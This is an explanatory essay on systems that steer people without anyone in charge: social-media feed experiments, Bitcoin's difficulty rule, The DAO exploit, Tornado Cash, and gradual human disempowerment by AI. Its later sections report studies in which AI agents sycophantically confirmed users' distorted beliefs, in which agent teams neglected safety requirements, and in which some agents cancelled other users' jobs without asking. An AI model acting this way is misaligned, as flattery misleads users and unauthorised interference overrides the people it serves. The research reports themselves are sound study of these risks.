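All the effects of switching the algorithm on were statistically significant, but switching it off had no significant effects. The sample for switching off was three times as large, so a shortage of participants doesn't explain the difference. Gauthier and colleagues combined all the questions on policy and current events and found that switching the algorithm on moved opinions 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, enough to take someone from the middle of a group to about the 55th percentile. Neither switch affected party loyalty or hostility to the other party.

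Switching the algorithm on also changed whom people followed. Compared with the chronological feed, it showed 58 per cent fewer posts from news organisations, 27 per cent more from political activists and 20 per cent more conservative posts, but only 3 per cent more liberal posts. Participants began to follow conservative activists, whose posts would then have appeared in their chronological feed too. This could explain why switching the algorithm off did nothing, since people who had used it for years had probably already followed the accounts it promoted.

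*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which the researchers changed the order of posts themselves. *Science* published it the next year as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. The researchers recruited 1,256 X users during the 2024 presidential campaign. A browser extension sent each person's feed to a language model, which checked posts for eight warning signs, such as hatred of the other party or support for political violence, and flagged political posts that showed at least four. After three days without changes, the extension moved flagged posts down the feed for one group and added more of them for another, for a week. Each group had its own control group.

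Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Seeing fewer hostile posts raised their ratings by 2.1 degrees, and seeing more lowered them by 2.5 degrees. The researchers compare these changes with about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. But the estimates are imprecise, and the true effect of reducing hostile posts could plausibly be from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees. Participants who saw fewer hostile posts also felt less angry and sad while scrolling, though the survey after the experiment found no lasting effect on emotions.

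A later field experiment, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), tested five alternative ranking algorithms, four of them designed to reduce polarisation. It found significant effects on three of its ten main outcomes: polarisation, how positive people's experiences were, and how long they were active on the platform.

### Why the results differ

The studies disagree less than their headlines suggest. Neither the Meta experiment nor the X experiment found a political effect from switching the algorithm off. Only the X experiment also tested switching an algorithm on, for people who had chosen a chronological feed. Those people may differ from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

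The experiments also changed different things. Switching from one kind of feed to another alters thousands of posts at once, including entertainment and news, and some of the effects may cancel out. Piccardi and colleagues targeted hostile posts and removed about 91 per cent of them from view. It is not surprising that removing these posts affected feelings towards the other party when switching feeds did not.

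Opinions about a current event may be easier to shift than loyalties people have held for decades. Gauthier and colleagues suspect that their results depend on X's owner and on the period they studied, so the same experiment on another platform could show no effect or a shift to the left.

None of these experiments can show what ranking does to a whole society. Suppose ranked feeds promote angry headlines, so newspapers write more of them and their share rises from 10 to 30 per cent. The control group reads the same newspapers as everyone else. If both groups become equally angry, researchers will find no effect, however large the effect on the country has been. To detect it, researchers would have to compare whole regions or countries with different feeds, over years rather than weeks.

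Short experiments can also overstate an effect. A change of two degrees after a week may disappear after a month, or people may get used to the new feed.

### What users notice

Piccardi and colleagues asked participants whether the browser extension had changed their experience of X. About 74 per cent had noticed no change, and others guessed at changes the researchers had not made. This resembles the rubber-band experiment, in which viewers watched someone control a knot and could not tell what she was doing.

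People can know that an algorithm ranks their feed and still overlook what it promotes. Participants in Gauthier's study knew which feed they were on, because the researchers were paying them to stay on it, but switching the algorithm on still changed their opinions. So this influence does not depend on people being unaware of the algorithm. It could still depend on their not knowing which way the algorithm leans, and researchers could test this by telling half the participants its leaning in advance.

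### The owners' control over the weights

One objection is that the companies that own feeds steer people, rather than the feeds themselves. A company can change its ranking weights overnight, and an engineer who raises the weight of a comment from 2 to 10 has decided that the post about the parking row will rank above the one about the puppy. Luo and colleagues report that platforms routinely raise the scores of sponsored videos, influencers and political messages.

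The objection holds for engagement, which companies deliberately train their algorithms to increase. It is weaker for effects that nobody chose. The operators of the platform that promoted sleep had full control of its scores and still got the opposite of what they wanted. Cristianini and colleagues say in the 2021 paper that engineers have no general method for making a social machine produce a chosen overall result, except in special cases such as auctions.

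X is a harder case because Elon Musk may have influenced what its algorithm promotes. The algorithm promoted conservative posts in 2023, after he had bought the company. But Gauthier and colleagues cite an earlier study which found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content when the company introduced it in 2016, so the lean may have begun as a by-product of pursuing engagement.

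Owners may also have more freedom than they admit. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in the time people spent on X, or in how often they liked and shared posts, when hostile posts appeared lower in their feeds. This weakens any claim that competition for attention forces companies to promote hostile posts, though a larger study might find a small drop in use. If any drop really is small, a company that knows about the harm and leaves the weights alone is responsible for it, even if it never intended the harm.

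### The five questions

Feed algorithms increase engagement, and switching on X's algorithm raised it by 0.14 standard deviations. It is less clear how well they maintain engagement when something disrupts it, because the sleep reminders did not reduce use and so left no drop to counteract. There is no evidence that any feed holds political opinion at a target. Researchers could test this by adding liberal posts to a conservative-leaning feed and checking whether the algorithm restores the old balance.

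The predictions change as users react, without anyone approving each change. Staff revise the weights and decide what the model should predict, so they choose whether to aim for engagement, and the algorithm learns only how to increase it.

A short-sighted ranking algorithm does not plan how to influence its users. One that maximises engagement over months could do something closer to planning, and selection among short-sighted algorithms can produce behaviour that looks planned. Researchers have shown both in simulations, but nobody has shown that a deployed feed plans to change people's preferences.

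Feeds do not seem to resist changes to their rules. But the effects of the old rules can last, because people keep following accounts that the algorithm once recommended.

A platform's owner can switch off its ranking algorithm, and in 2023 X's users could avoid it by choosing another tab. Three-quarters of the participants in Gauthier's study had stayed with the ranked feed, which was the default. Those who left it during the experiment kept their opinions for at least the next seven weeks.

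## Blockchain programs that no one owns

Some blockchain programs that handle money have no owner and no off switch, because their designers deliberately gave up control. That makes them a good place to look for rules that govern with nobody in charge. By contrast, a company can change its feed's ranking overnight, and Australian officials could have dropped Robodebt's formula whenever they chose.

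A blockchain is a record of transactions that many independent computers hold in identical copies. New transactions go into batches called blocks. Each block contains a short code calculated from the block before it, so altering an old entry would invalidate every later block. The computers accept only blocks that follow shared rules, such as the ban on spending the same coin twice. Bitcoin, the first successful blockchain, has run since January 2009.

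A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain. People send it money or data, and the computers in the network run it and record the result. For example, a contract might transfer a digital concert ticket to whoever pays a set price. Ethereum, a blockchain launched in 2015, made such programs much easier to write. A developer can keep the power to change a contract or give it up permanently. If they give it up, the program works the same way for as long as the network runs it.

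### Bitcoin's thermostat

Bitcoin's miners compete to add the next block. Their computers guess at a number that meets an arbitrary mathematical condition, and whoever finds one first adds the block and collects new bitcoins. A setting called the difficulty determines how many guesses this takes on average. Blocks should arrive about every ten minutes, but they would come faster whenever miners bought more computers. The software therefore recalculates the difficulty after every 2,016 blocks, which ought to take two weeks:

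new difficulty = old difficulty × (two weeks / time the 2,016 blocks took)

Bitcoin's difficulty doubles if the last 2,016 blocks took one week instead of the intended two, and halves if they took four. A single adjustment can't raise or lower it by more than a factor of four. Suppose nine-tenths of the computing power disappears just after an adjustment. Blocks now take 100 minutes each instead of ten, so the next adjustment is 20 weeks away. The formula gives a tenth of the old difficulty, but the limit allows only a cut to a quarter, which brings the time per block down to 25 minutes. Five weeks later the difficulty falls the rest of the way, and blocks take ten minutes again.

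A milder version of this happened in 2021, when China forced out its miners, who had supplied nearly half of the world's computing power for Bitcoin. Blocks slowed to almost 14 minutes on average. On 3 July the difficulty of mining fell by 28 per cent, the largest drop until then, and blocks soon came at about the normal pace. This is unusually good evidence of steering, because anyone can read the rule and work out that without it, blocks would have stayed slow until the miners had set up their machines in other countries.

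Like other control systems, the rule controls a measured value. The software bases this value on the times that miners write on their blocks, and it lets everything else vary, including how much electricity they use. Since April 2024, each block has brought its miner 3.125 new bitcoins, which comes to about 450 a day for all miners. At a price of $80,000 per bitcoin, a day's new bitcoins are worth $36 million. If the price doubled, miners could profitably spend up to twice as much on machines and power, but they would still receive about 450 bitcoins a day in total. Researchers at the University of Cambridge estimated in 2025 that mining used about half a per cent of the world's electricity. This electricity use is Bitcoin's largest physical effect, but it is a by-product that the rules do nothing to hold steady.

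### Whether Bitcoin is alive

The American cryptographer Ralph Merkle invented a way of summarising data that Bitcoin uses. In *DAOs, Democracy and Governance*, Merkle (2016) called Bitcoin "the first example of a new form of life". He argued that it lives because people will pay for its service and it can pay people to keep it going. Shutting down every computer that runs it would kill it, but he thought the only realistic way was to make it so obsolete that it starved.

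The difficulty rule makes the payments better at keeping and attracting miners. Suppose a woman owns 1 per cent of the computing power, and other miners with half of the total shut down. Her share of the blocks doubles, but blocks come half as often, so at first she earns no more per day. Once the difficulty has halved, she earns twice as many bitcoins for the same electricity. This gives her a good reason to stay, and some of those who left a reason to return. But the payments only work if people want bitcoins, and adjusting the difficulty cannot guarantee that.

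Merkle also wrote, wrongly, that Bitcoin can't be changed or even interrupted. In August 2010 someone used a bug to create 184 billion bitcoins, although there should never be more than 21 million. Developers published a fix within hours, and miners switched to a version of the record without the extra coins. Bitcoin is hard to change unless most of the people who run it agree.

The comparison with life is more useful for explaining how Bitcoin survives. Bitcoin pays people to keep it running, much as wheat feeds the people who sow it, and wheat does this without any awareness of them. Merkle expected selection to act on such programs too, as people copied them and abandoned the less useful ones. He worried that a program that ignored human welfare might outcompete one that took it into account.

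### Merkle's replacement for Congress

Merkle hoped to build a government out of such software. He called it a DAO Democracy, after the decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), an organisation whose rules run as programs on a blockchain. (Some people count Bitcoin itself as the first DAO, but according to *Decentralized Autonomous Organization*, an entry in Internet Policy Review, the term now refers to organisations built on top of an existing blockchain.)

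Citizens would no longer vote for candidates or policies. Once a year, each would rate the past year from 0 to 1, and the average would be that year's welfare. The system would try to raise a long-run figure:

long-run welfare = 5% of this year's welfare + 95% of next year's long-run welfare

This gives the current year a weight of 5 per cent, the next 4.75 per cent, the one after 4.51 per cent, and so on. For every bill, traders would bet on the long-run figure in two markets, one assuming that the bill passed and the other that it failed. Suppose the markets predict 0.62 if the city cuts bus fares and 0.60 if it doesn't. If the first figure stays higher for a week, the cut becomes law. The organisers then refund the bets that assumed the other outcome, and the remaining bets eventually pay out according to how citizens rate their lives.

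Merkle's system would be much closer to an agent than Bitcoin is. If a policy started making people miserable, traders would expect lower ratings, and the system would adopt bills to reverse it. Merkle liked that it would ask people only what they know best, which is whether they have had a good year. He also described a nightmare in which the system stimulates the pleasure centres of everyone's brain so that they always answer 1. Traders would also ignore a 20 per cent risk that a policy would end the world, because nobody could collect on that bet. He suggested asking a committee of experts about such risks, which would bring back some of the human judgment he wanted to replace.

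### The DAO and its missing money

The first DAO to attract wide attention was a much less ambitious investment fund named The DAO. In the spring of 2016, about 11,000 people put in ether, Ethereum's currency, worth around $150 million. Investors would vote on projects in proportion to their stakes, and the program would pay for the ones they approved. DuPont (2017) describes it as an experiment whose makers promised a transparent, efficient, fair and democratic way of organising people.

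An investor who disliked the fund's decisions could leave with her share. The fund's program sent the money first and only then set her balance to zero. If the recipient was another program, it could request the same money again between the two steps. A program with a stake of 100 ether that made 30 requests would receive 3,000. On 17 June an unknown person used this flaw to move about 3.6 million ether, nearly a third of the fund, into a copy of the fund, where a waiting period locked it up for several weeks. Volunteers then used the same flaw to drain most of the rest in order to give it back.

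Anyone could read the code before the attack, and some programmers had already pointed out this type of flaw. Five days before the attack, one of the fund's creators announced that the flaw put none of the money at risk. Publishing a rule evidently does not ensure that people understand what it will do, even when they have $150 million at stake.

People disagreed about whether the attacker was a thief. The fund's written terms gave its code priority over any explanation of it, and the code had allowed every withdrawal. In an anonymous letter, possibly a hoax, someone claiming to be the attacker called the ether a legitimate reward. Many people with no sympathy for the attacker agreed that "code is law", meaning that whatever the program does is final. The American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig had made the phrase famous in 1999 with a different meaning. He argued that software restricts people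 much as law does, so citizens should care who writes it.

The best argument for leaving the money where it was is that moving it would set a precedent. People were paying for a system that nobody could overrule, and if the community overruled it once for a sympathetic cause, a government or a powerful investor could ask for the same treatment. The argument for moving the money is that investors had agreed to a fund that they thought would return each share only once, and courts can correct a contract when a drafting mistake defeats what both sides meant. The code also could not distinguish the attacker from the volunteers, because both made the same requests, though for opposite reasons. It determined where the ether went, but people still had to decide whether to accept the result.

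Most of them did not accept it. In an informal vote weighted by holdings of ether, 87 per cent supported a rescue, although the voters held only about 5 per cent of all ether. On 20 July most of the network switched to new software that moved the money to a contract from which investors could claim refunds. The old withdrawals stayed in the record, but the new software cancelled their effect.

Some people refused to switch and kept the old rules and balances under the name Ethereum Classic. Anyone who had owned ether before the split now owned the same amount on each chain, and the attacker kept the stolen money on Ethereum Classic. Nobody could force the dissenters to stop, but they could not prevent most developers and users from leaving. With fewer miners, Ethereum Classic was easier to attack. Several times in 2020, attackers assembled more computing power than the rest of the network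 and replaced recent parts of the record, which let them spend coins twice. The dissenters have also changed their own rules, for instance by capping the supply of the currency, and people still had to uphold the principle they had defended about when to change the rules.

### The program that the Treasury sanctioned

Tornado Cash hides who is paying whom. A blockchain is public, so anyone who learns which address belongs to a user can trace her payments. With Tornado Cash, she deposits a fixed sum, such as 100 ether, into a shared pool and receives a secret password, which she later uses to withdraw 100 ether to a new address. The link is obvious if she is the only depositor, but if five people have each deposited 100 ether, an observer has a one-in-five chance of guessing whose withdrawal it was.

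The developers uploaded the programs in 2019 and could at first update the pools. They gave up this power permanently in 2020, after a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants. They then created a DAO whose members could vote on new projects and optional features but could not change the pools.

The US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash in August 2022, making it illegal for Americans to use it. According to government figures in Reuters' *US scraps sanctions on Tornado Cash*, the program was used to launder more than $7 billion, including over $455 million stolen by Lazarus, a North Korean hacking group. Six users sued, including Tyler Almeida, who had used the program to donate to Ukraine without letting Russian hackers trace the gift to him.

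A federal appeals court ruled for the users in November 2024. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, Judge Willett (2024) explained that the law let the government block "property" in which a foreigner had an interest, and that property must be something a person can own. Owners can normally keep other people out, but nobody could keep anyone out of the pools, and the sanctions did not stop the North Koreans from withdrawing their money.

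The Treasury replied that its regulations counted contracts and services as property. Willett held that the pools were neither. A contract needs at least two parties, and there was nobody on the other side of a deposit. The lower court had compared the pools to a vending machine, which makes a standing offer to anyone with a coin, but a vending machine has an owner who can unplug it. A service, he wrote, involves human effort, and the pools were more like a tool people use to provide one.

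The law has long treated companies as persons, so courts can fine them. With the pools, there was no person or property for the law to act against. But the ruling concerned the meaning of one word in a 1977 law, which Willett noted Congress could update. The court did not decide that a government may never restrict such programs, and it left open whether Tornado Cash as an organisation was an "entity" that the Treasury could sanction.

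On 21 March 2025, the Treasury lifted its sanctions on Tornado Cash instead of appealing (Venable, *A Legal Whirlwind Settles*, 2025). Its announcement cited "novel legal and policy issues" (quoted in Steptoe, *Treasury Department Delists Tornado Cash Following the Fifth Circuit's Decision*). The next month, a judge in Texas barred the Treasury from imposing the same sanctions again.

### Punishing the programmers

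Reed Smith's *The Fifth Circuit Limits OFAC's Ability to Sanction Crypto Transactions* points out that the ruling left prosecutors' powers largely intact. A Dutch court had already convicted one of the developers, Alexey Pertsev, of money laundering in May 2024 and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison, and he appealed. American prosecutors charged two others, Roman Storm and Roman Semenov. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business but could not agree on charges of conspiring to launder money and to violate sanctions. Storm asked the judge to overturn the conviction.

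Someone who operates a mixer himself is easier to prosecute. Roman Sterlingov ran Bitcoin Fog, and Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* reports that an appeals court upheld his conviction. Arresting the operator can shut down such a service. Imprisoning Pertsev did not affect the pools, although it may have discouraged other programmers from building something similar.

The property ruling gives developers a reason to give up control early, because a contract they can still change may be open to sanctions. Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* notes that some legislation instead requires a DAO's contracts to remain "capable of upgrade or amendment". Lawmakers who want somebody to be able to correct a program should probably prefer that requirement, although it keeps a person in charge whom others can bribe or threaten.

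### Whether scattered users can stop it

Smart contracts run on the computers of validators, the people whose machines add blocks to Ethereum, although Willett's opinion describes the contracts as working without them. Validators can refuse to include a transaction, and many did so after the sanctions. By November 2022, more than 70 per cent of new blocks came through services that left out transactions with the sanctioned addresses.

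Refusing had little effect, because a transaction needs only one willing validator. Ethereum adds a block every 12 seconds. If three-quarters of blocks exclude Tornado Cash, a withdrawal takes four blocks on average, or 48 seconds. If 99 per cent exclude it, the wait is about 20 minutes. To stop withdrawals completely, a majority of validators would also have to keep rejecting any block that contained one. The rescue of The DAO's investors shows that a scattered community can reach such an agreement within weeks, but in that case many of its members wanted their money back.

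Users can also weaken the program by leaving. Use of Tornado Cash fell sharply after the sanctions. If a pool shrinks from 1,000 depositors to 50, the chance of correctly guessing who made a withdrawal rises from 0.1 to 2 per cent. Law-abiding users are the most likely to leave, so those who remain also look more suspicious. The sanctions could therefore make the program less useful to North Korea without changing its code.

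Programs like these steer only a small part of society. A smart contract can transfer ownership of a digital token within seconds, but if the token is supposed to represent a flat, somebody still has to persuade a court and a bailiff to remove the tenant. A contract also depends on people or other software to report outside facts, such as whether a crop failed. Tornado Cash affects the world mostly by making one government policy harder to enforce. That can matter a great deal, because North Korea spends stolen money on weapons, but the pools influence crime more or less passively, by being available.

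### The five questions

Bitcoin keeps the pace of its blocks steady despite disturbances, and the evidence for this is better than for any of the earlier cases. However, block pace is a narrow quantity that few people outside the network care about. Tornado Cash's pools do not keep any quantity steady, since they treat every deposit the same way whatever the consequences.

The same formula resets Bitcoin's mining difficulty about every two weeks. Only people change the rules, as they did for Bitcoin in 2010 and Ethereum in 2016. After the 2020 ceremony, nobody could revise the pools based on experience without changing Ethereum itself.

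None of these programs plans ahead, but miners do when they decide whether a new machine will pay for itself before it becomes obsolete. Merkle's government would rely on traders' forecasts, so most of its foresight would also come from people.

Blockchains protect their rules. If one miner alters her software to award herself extra coins, the other computers reject her blocks without anyone having to notice or object. In Powers's terms, the rules are a controlled variable, at least when disturbances are small. This protection fails when most people install software with different rules, because their computers then enforce those rules just as strictly.

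People can stop these programs if enough users agree to, and anyone can quit using them immediately. A single government has much less power over them than over a company. When China drove out its miners, the rest of the network was producing blocks on schedule again within a month or two.

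## Institutions run by AI that no longer depend on people

Bitcoin would stop without miners, just as companies, courts and governments would stop without staff. This dependence gives people some influence even over institutions that never consult them. A strike, for example, works only because the employer needs the strikers.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that institutions serve people largely because they depend on them, and that AI could end this dependence. The paper calls the result gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces people in them.

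### Why institutions serve people

People influence large systems deliberately when they vote, boycott a company or go on strike. They also influence these systems without trying, because the systems depend on their work, thought and cooperation. Kulveit and colleagues think we underrate this second kind of influence because nobody has ever lived without it.

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP and pay for work about 60 per cent. Firms make what people want because people can pay for it, and most people get their money from work. If AI did most jobs more cheaply, less money would reach workers, and firms would have less reason to make what they want. A firm that insisted on close human oversight would lose business to faster and cheaper rivals. Expecting this change could speed it up, since few people will spend years training for a job they think will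 disappear.

People might grow richer while their share of the economy shrinks. Suppose households spend 70 of every 100 units in an economy. Years later the economy is ten times as large, and households spend 140 of its 1,000 units. They can buy twice as much, but their share has fallen from 70 to 14 per cent, and most production now serves other purposes, such as building more computing centres. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until some people can't afford necessities.

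Customs and beliefs have also needed people, because they could spread only from person to person. This limited the harm they could do, since a sect that forbade its members to eat would soon die out. If AI systems wrote, chose and passed on most of what people read, a harmful idea could keep spreading after it had ruined its human followers. A mild early example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and those texts became training data for later models. A few lines of prompting could soon bring out a similar persona in another company's model.

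Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Suppose a government spends $10,000 on training that raises a worker's lifetime earnings by $50,000. At a tax rate of 30 per cent, it gets $15,000 back. If AI has taken over most of the work she trained for and her earnings rise by only $10,000, it gets back $3,000. The government now loses money on the training, though it may still pay for it because voters insist. States that live on oil revenue already depend less on their citizens, and they can use the money to keep elites and the army loyal. Soldiers and police can also refuse to fire on a crowd, a check that would weaken if machines did their work.

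### How one loss leads to another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that an obvious remedy, taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income, would give the state more power over its citizens. People would depend on the state's payments just as it stopped needing their taxes. Similarly, a state that protects people from manipulative AI content gains power over what they hear. Meanwhile, AI companies could spend their growing profits on influencing laws and public opinion.

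This could happen without any AI system seeking power. Each system could do exactly what its owner asked, and each owner could be trying only to keep up with competitors, like the fish farmers in Alexander's "Meditations on Moloch". The paper concludes that the process could end in human extinction and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

The argument may put too much weight on usefulness. Democracies pay pensions to millions of people whose work they no longer need, partly because pensioners vote. Deliberate influence, such as voting, can evidently protect people with little economic leverage. But pensioners live among workers who expect to retire, in states that still need those workers. Nobody knows how well voting would protect people if the state needed hardly anyone.

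Other writers expect a slow decline by different routes. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises two such accounts, both from 2025. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes an accumulative risk, in which many smaller harms, including manipulation, security threats, surveillance, loss of trust, economic disruption and violations of rights, weaken society until it collapses. A town, for example, can get through a long power cut if its shops accept cash and people believe official advice, but the same power cut could be a disaster if neither is true any more. Krook expects a "slow and irrevocable decline" in human autonomy as people hand their decisions to AI without challenging it, until they pass a tipping point and lose control of society. Institutions break down in Kasirzadeh's account, but in the relative version of gradual disempowerment they may run better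 than ever, which would make the loss of control harder to notice.

### Whether people would fight back

Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that these accounts are technologically deterministic, meaning that they treat technology as the main cause of social change and people as onlookers. He says they include only positive feedback, which amplifies a change, and leave out negative feedback, which counteracts it. That is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who describe people's usefulness as a source of correction that AI would weaken. But they say much less about the new resistance that AI might provoke.

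Jedlička thinks several social mechanisms could change the course of events:

- People act on their interpretation of events. If the public blames AI for layoffs, protests may follow even if bad management was the real cause.
- They also organise. English textile workers, the Luddites, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly over AI.
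- Early decisions are hard to undo, as when a British law of 1846 settled a dispute over the width of railway tracks. The European Union, China and the United States are already making different choices about AI, so a uniform worldwide slide is unlikely.
- Some people become attached to AI companions, while others resist anything that seems to threaten their freedom. The first group might defend AI politically and the second oppose it.

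He describes a possible social singularity, a sudden break in society caused by the expectation that AI is about to surpass people. This could happen before any such AI exists, and might even prevent its development. Dubarle's remark about government forecasts applies here too, since people may respond to a prediction in a way that makes it false.

Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, that a failed revolt can strengthen the order it attacked, and that gradual disempowerment might proceed for a long time before any upheaval interrupts it. He doesn't offer a method for working out which mechanism would prevail.

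The best reply, drawing on Kulveit and colleagues, is that people's ability to resist depends on their being useful, and AI threatens that usefulness. The screenwriters had leverage because studios still needed them to write scripts. A revolution is a last resort, and AI surveillance could let a government stop one before it began. Resistance would also have to succeed in many places, because a country that restrained AI would fear falling behind one that didn't.

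The mechanisms on Jedlička's list could work if people object while employers and governments still need them. But rising incomes would make early objections less likely, and by the time the loss of influence became obvious, a strike might no longer cause any disruption.

### Evidence from conversations with AI

Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring disempowerment across whole societies, for example by tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, but the best available data are about individuals. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week of December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, and the other two had helped to write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

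Under one definition, a person is disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgments are not really her own, or her actions don't fit her values. Suppose a woman who wants to save a forest has no time to write to the council, so she asks an AI to do it. If the letter doesn't express her view, she has been disempowered, even though she could have written a better one herself. Losing a skill is not enough to count as disempowerment, because someone who has forgotten how to steer by the stars can still get where she wants to go with satellite navigation.

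A chat rarely reveals what someone truly values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for such harm. One Claude model removed irrelevant conversations, and another rated the potential for harm in the rest from none to severe. The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user regretting a message that the AI had drafted.

| Finding | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
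| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% |
| Signs that a user had adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis | about 0.3% |

If people had 100 million conversations with AI a day, the first figure would mean 76,000 such conversations daily. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some form of disempowerment, the highest rate of any topic, compared with less than 1 per cent in software development. When the AI distorted users' beliefs, it more often did so by agreeing too eagerly with what they already thought, for instance by confirming that colleagues or spies were persecuting them. It rarely did so by inventing facts.

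These estimates are rough. More than 95 per cent of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale, and a few mistakes can greatly change the size of a category this rare. People who regret following advice often won't return to say so, and Sharma and colleagues think their figures for actual harm are probably too low.

This is linked to steering because users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Companies use human feedback to train their models, so they could end up encouraging such conversations without intending to, much as a social media feed can end up promoting angry posts. These conversations became more common in feedback data from late 2024 to late 2025. The researchers don't know why, and a change in who submitted feedback could explain it.

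None of this shows that people are losing influence over institutions. Someone who has an AI write their love letters can still vote and hold a job. Sharma and colleagues suggest that deferring to AI could come to weaken that influence through people's work. If people who defer to AI outcompete people who don't, more and more important work will reflect values that nobody fully holds.

### When AI agents work together

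An institution run by AI would probably consist of many agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on their own. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) reports that across 12 tasks, teams of agents got better business results than single agents but followed their guidelines less closely. In a competitive market, an institution would gain from the better results and might not be penalised for following guidelines less closely.

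Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, investigated why this happens. In one task, agents had to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so even perfect software would have to treat 27 people, at an average cost of

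(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445

The agents could not reach both targets and had to choose between saving lives and saving money.

In the teams, a manager divided the work among eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught by the team's software was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by a single agent's software. With two less capable models, the gap was about 5 points or less. But on another task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. Testing a single agent therefore gives little information about how a team of them will behave.

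The researchers' main explanation is diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Teams tested the finished software less often than single agents did, noticed the danger to patients less often, and were less likely to fix it when they did notice. Across all the models, these three differences accounted for all but 4 points of the single agents' 24-point lead over teams. The explanation worked less well in the news task. Robodebt's officials also left an obvious problem to one another, but the researchers could rerun their AI organisation about 30 times with one rule changed. Having agents review each other's work or discuss it in a group chat did not reliably help. The best remedy was to appoint one agent as safety lead, with authority to change anyone's work, and to give every agent a written statement of the safety requirements.

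In that study, the agents had a common goal. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, gave each agent a different user to serve. In one test, researchers' agents shared a budget of computing time that was too small for all their jobs. In others, agents competed to get code into a software release, or to book urgent appointments at a clinic that was already full. The table compares one agent serving everyone with a team that had one agent per user. It gives results for Claude Opus 5 as a percentage of the best possible outcome:

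| Task | One agent for everyone | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64 | 30 |
| Software release | 92 | 81 |
| Clinic, with facts spread over several calls | 85 | 70 |

The agents in the table could message each other, and when the researchers removed messaging in the budget test, the team's score fell to 7. Agents in larger teams also left more of the work to others. With Claude Sonnet 5, 66 per cent of agents in teams of four did anything, compared with 10 per cent in teams of sixteen. Some GPT and Qwen agents repeatedly cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without asking, and episodes with such interference usually scored higher.

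The agents drew on a common budget rather than bidding for it, so they couldn't use prices to judge whose job mattered most, which weakens these results as evidence for central planning. Better rules also helped a great deal. When Paliskara and colleagues told the clinic's agents to put urgent patients first and finish each booking before ending the call, the Opus 5 teams' scores rose from about 71 to 95 per cent across all the clinic scenarios, compared with 84 per cent for the single agent.

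Agents can also fail together because they are too similar. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave 50 GPT agents a tip about which road to use. When they added a sentence warning that others might follow the tip, the agents crowded onto one road and left the other nearly empty. Average travel time rose from 64 to 95 minutes, although any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching. In groups of 15 agents and 5 people, the people increasingly took the empty road and averaged 44 minutes, while the agents averaged 80. An institution that replaced its staff with copies of a few models would lose the human variety that helped here.

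Smarter agents may not solve such problems. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) finds that whether sophistication helps depends on how much of a scarce resource is available per agent.

### What governments have handed over

The most famous AI official is Diella, a virtual assistant that Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named as a minister in September 2025. He wanted it to remove corruption from government purchasing. More than a year later, Diella's role was still mostly a plan.

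In a 2026 speech, published in the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, Rama said the government was ready to start building the new procurement system. Diella would collect information about bidders from more than 40 public registers and oversee the drafting of specifications and the evaluation of bids. The agency's summary adds that people will still make the decisions. The agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike* reports that the economy minister was aiming for autumn of the following year, while the headline of Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* puts the start of AI use "within the autumn". 24 Orë's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* reports that Rama also announced a second assistant, Gjoni.

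*Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption* (Sula, 2026) calls Diella a smokescreen for embezzlement. Prosecutors have opened a major investigation into the state agency that developed it, according to Gazeta Telegraf's *Pengmarrje dhe ryshfete në kuti vere*, which cites the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project. People still write the software minister's code and choose its data. By Rama's own figures, people had cut the share of tenders without competition from 31 per cent in 2012 to 2.4 per cent before the new system existed.

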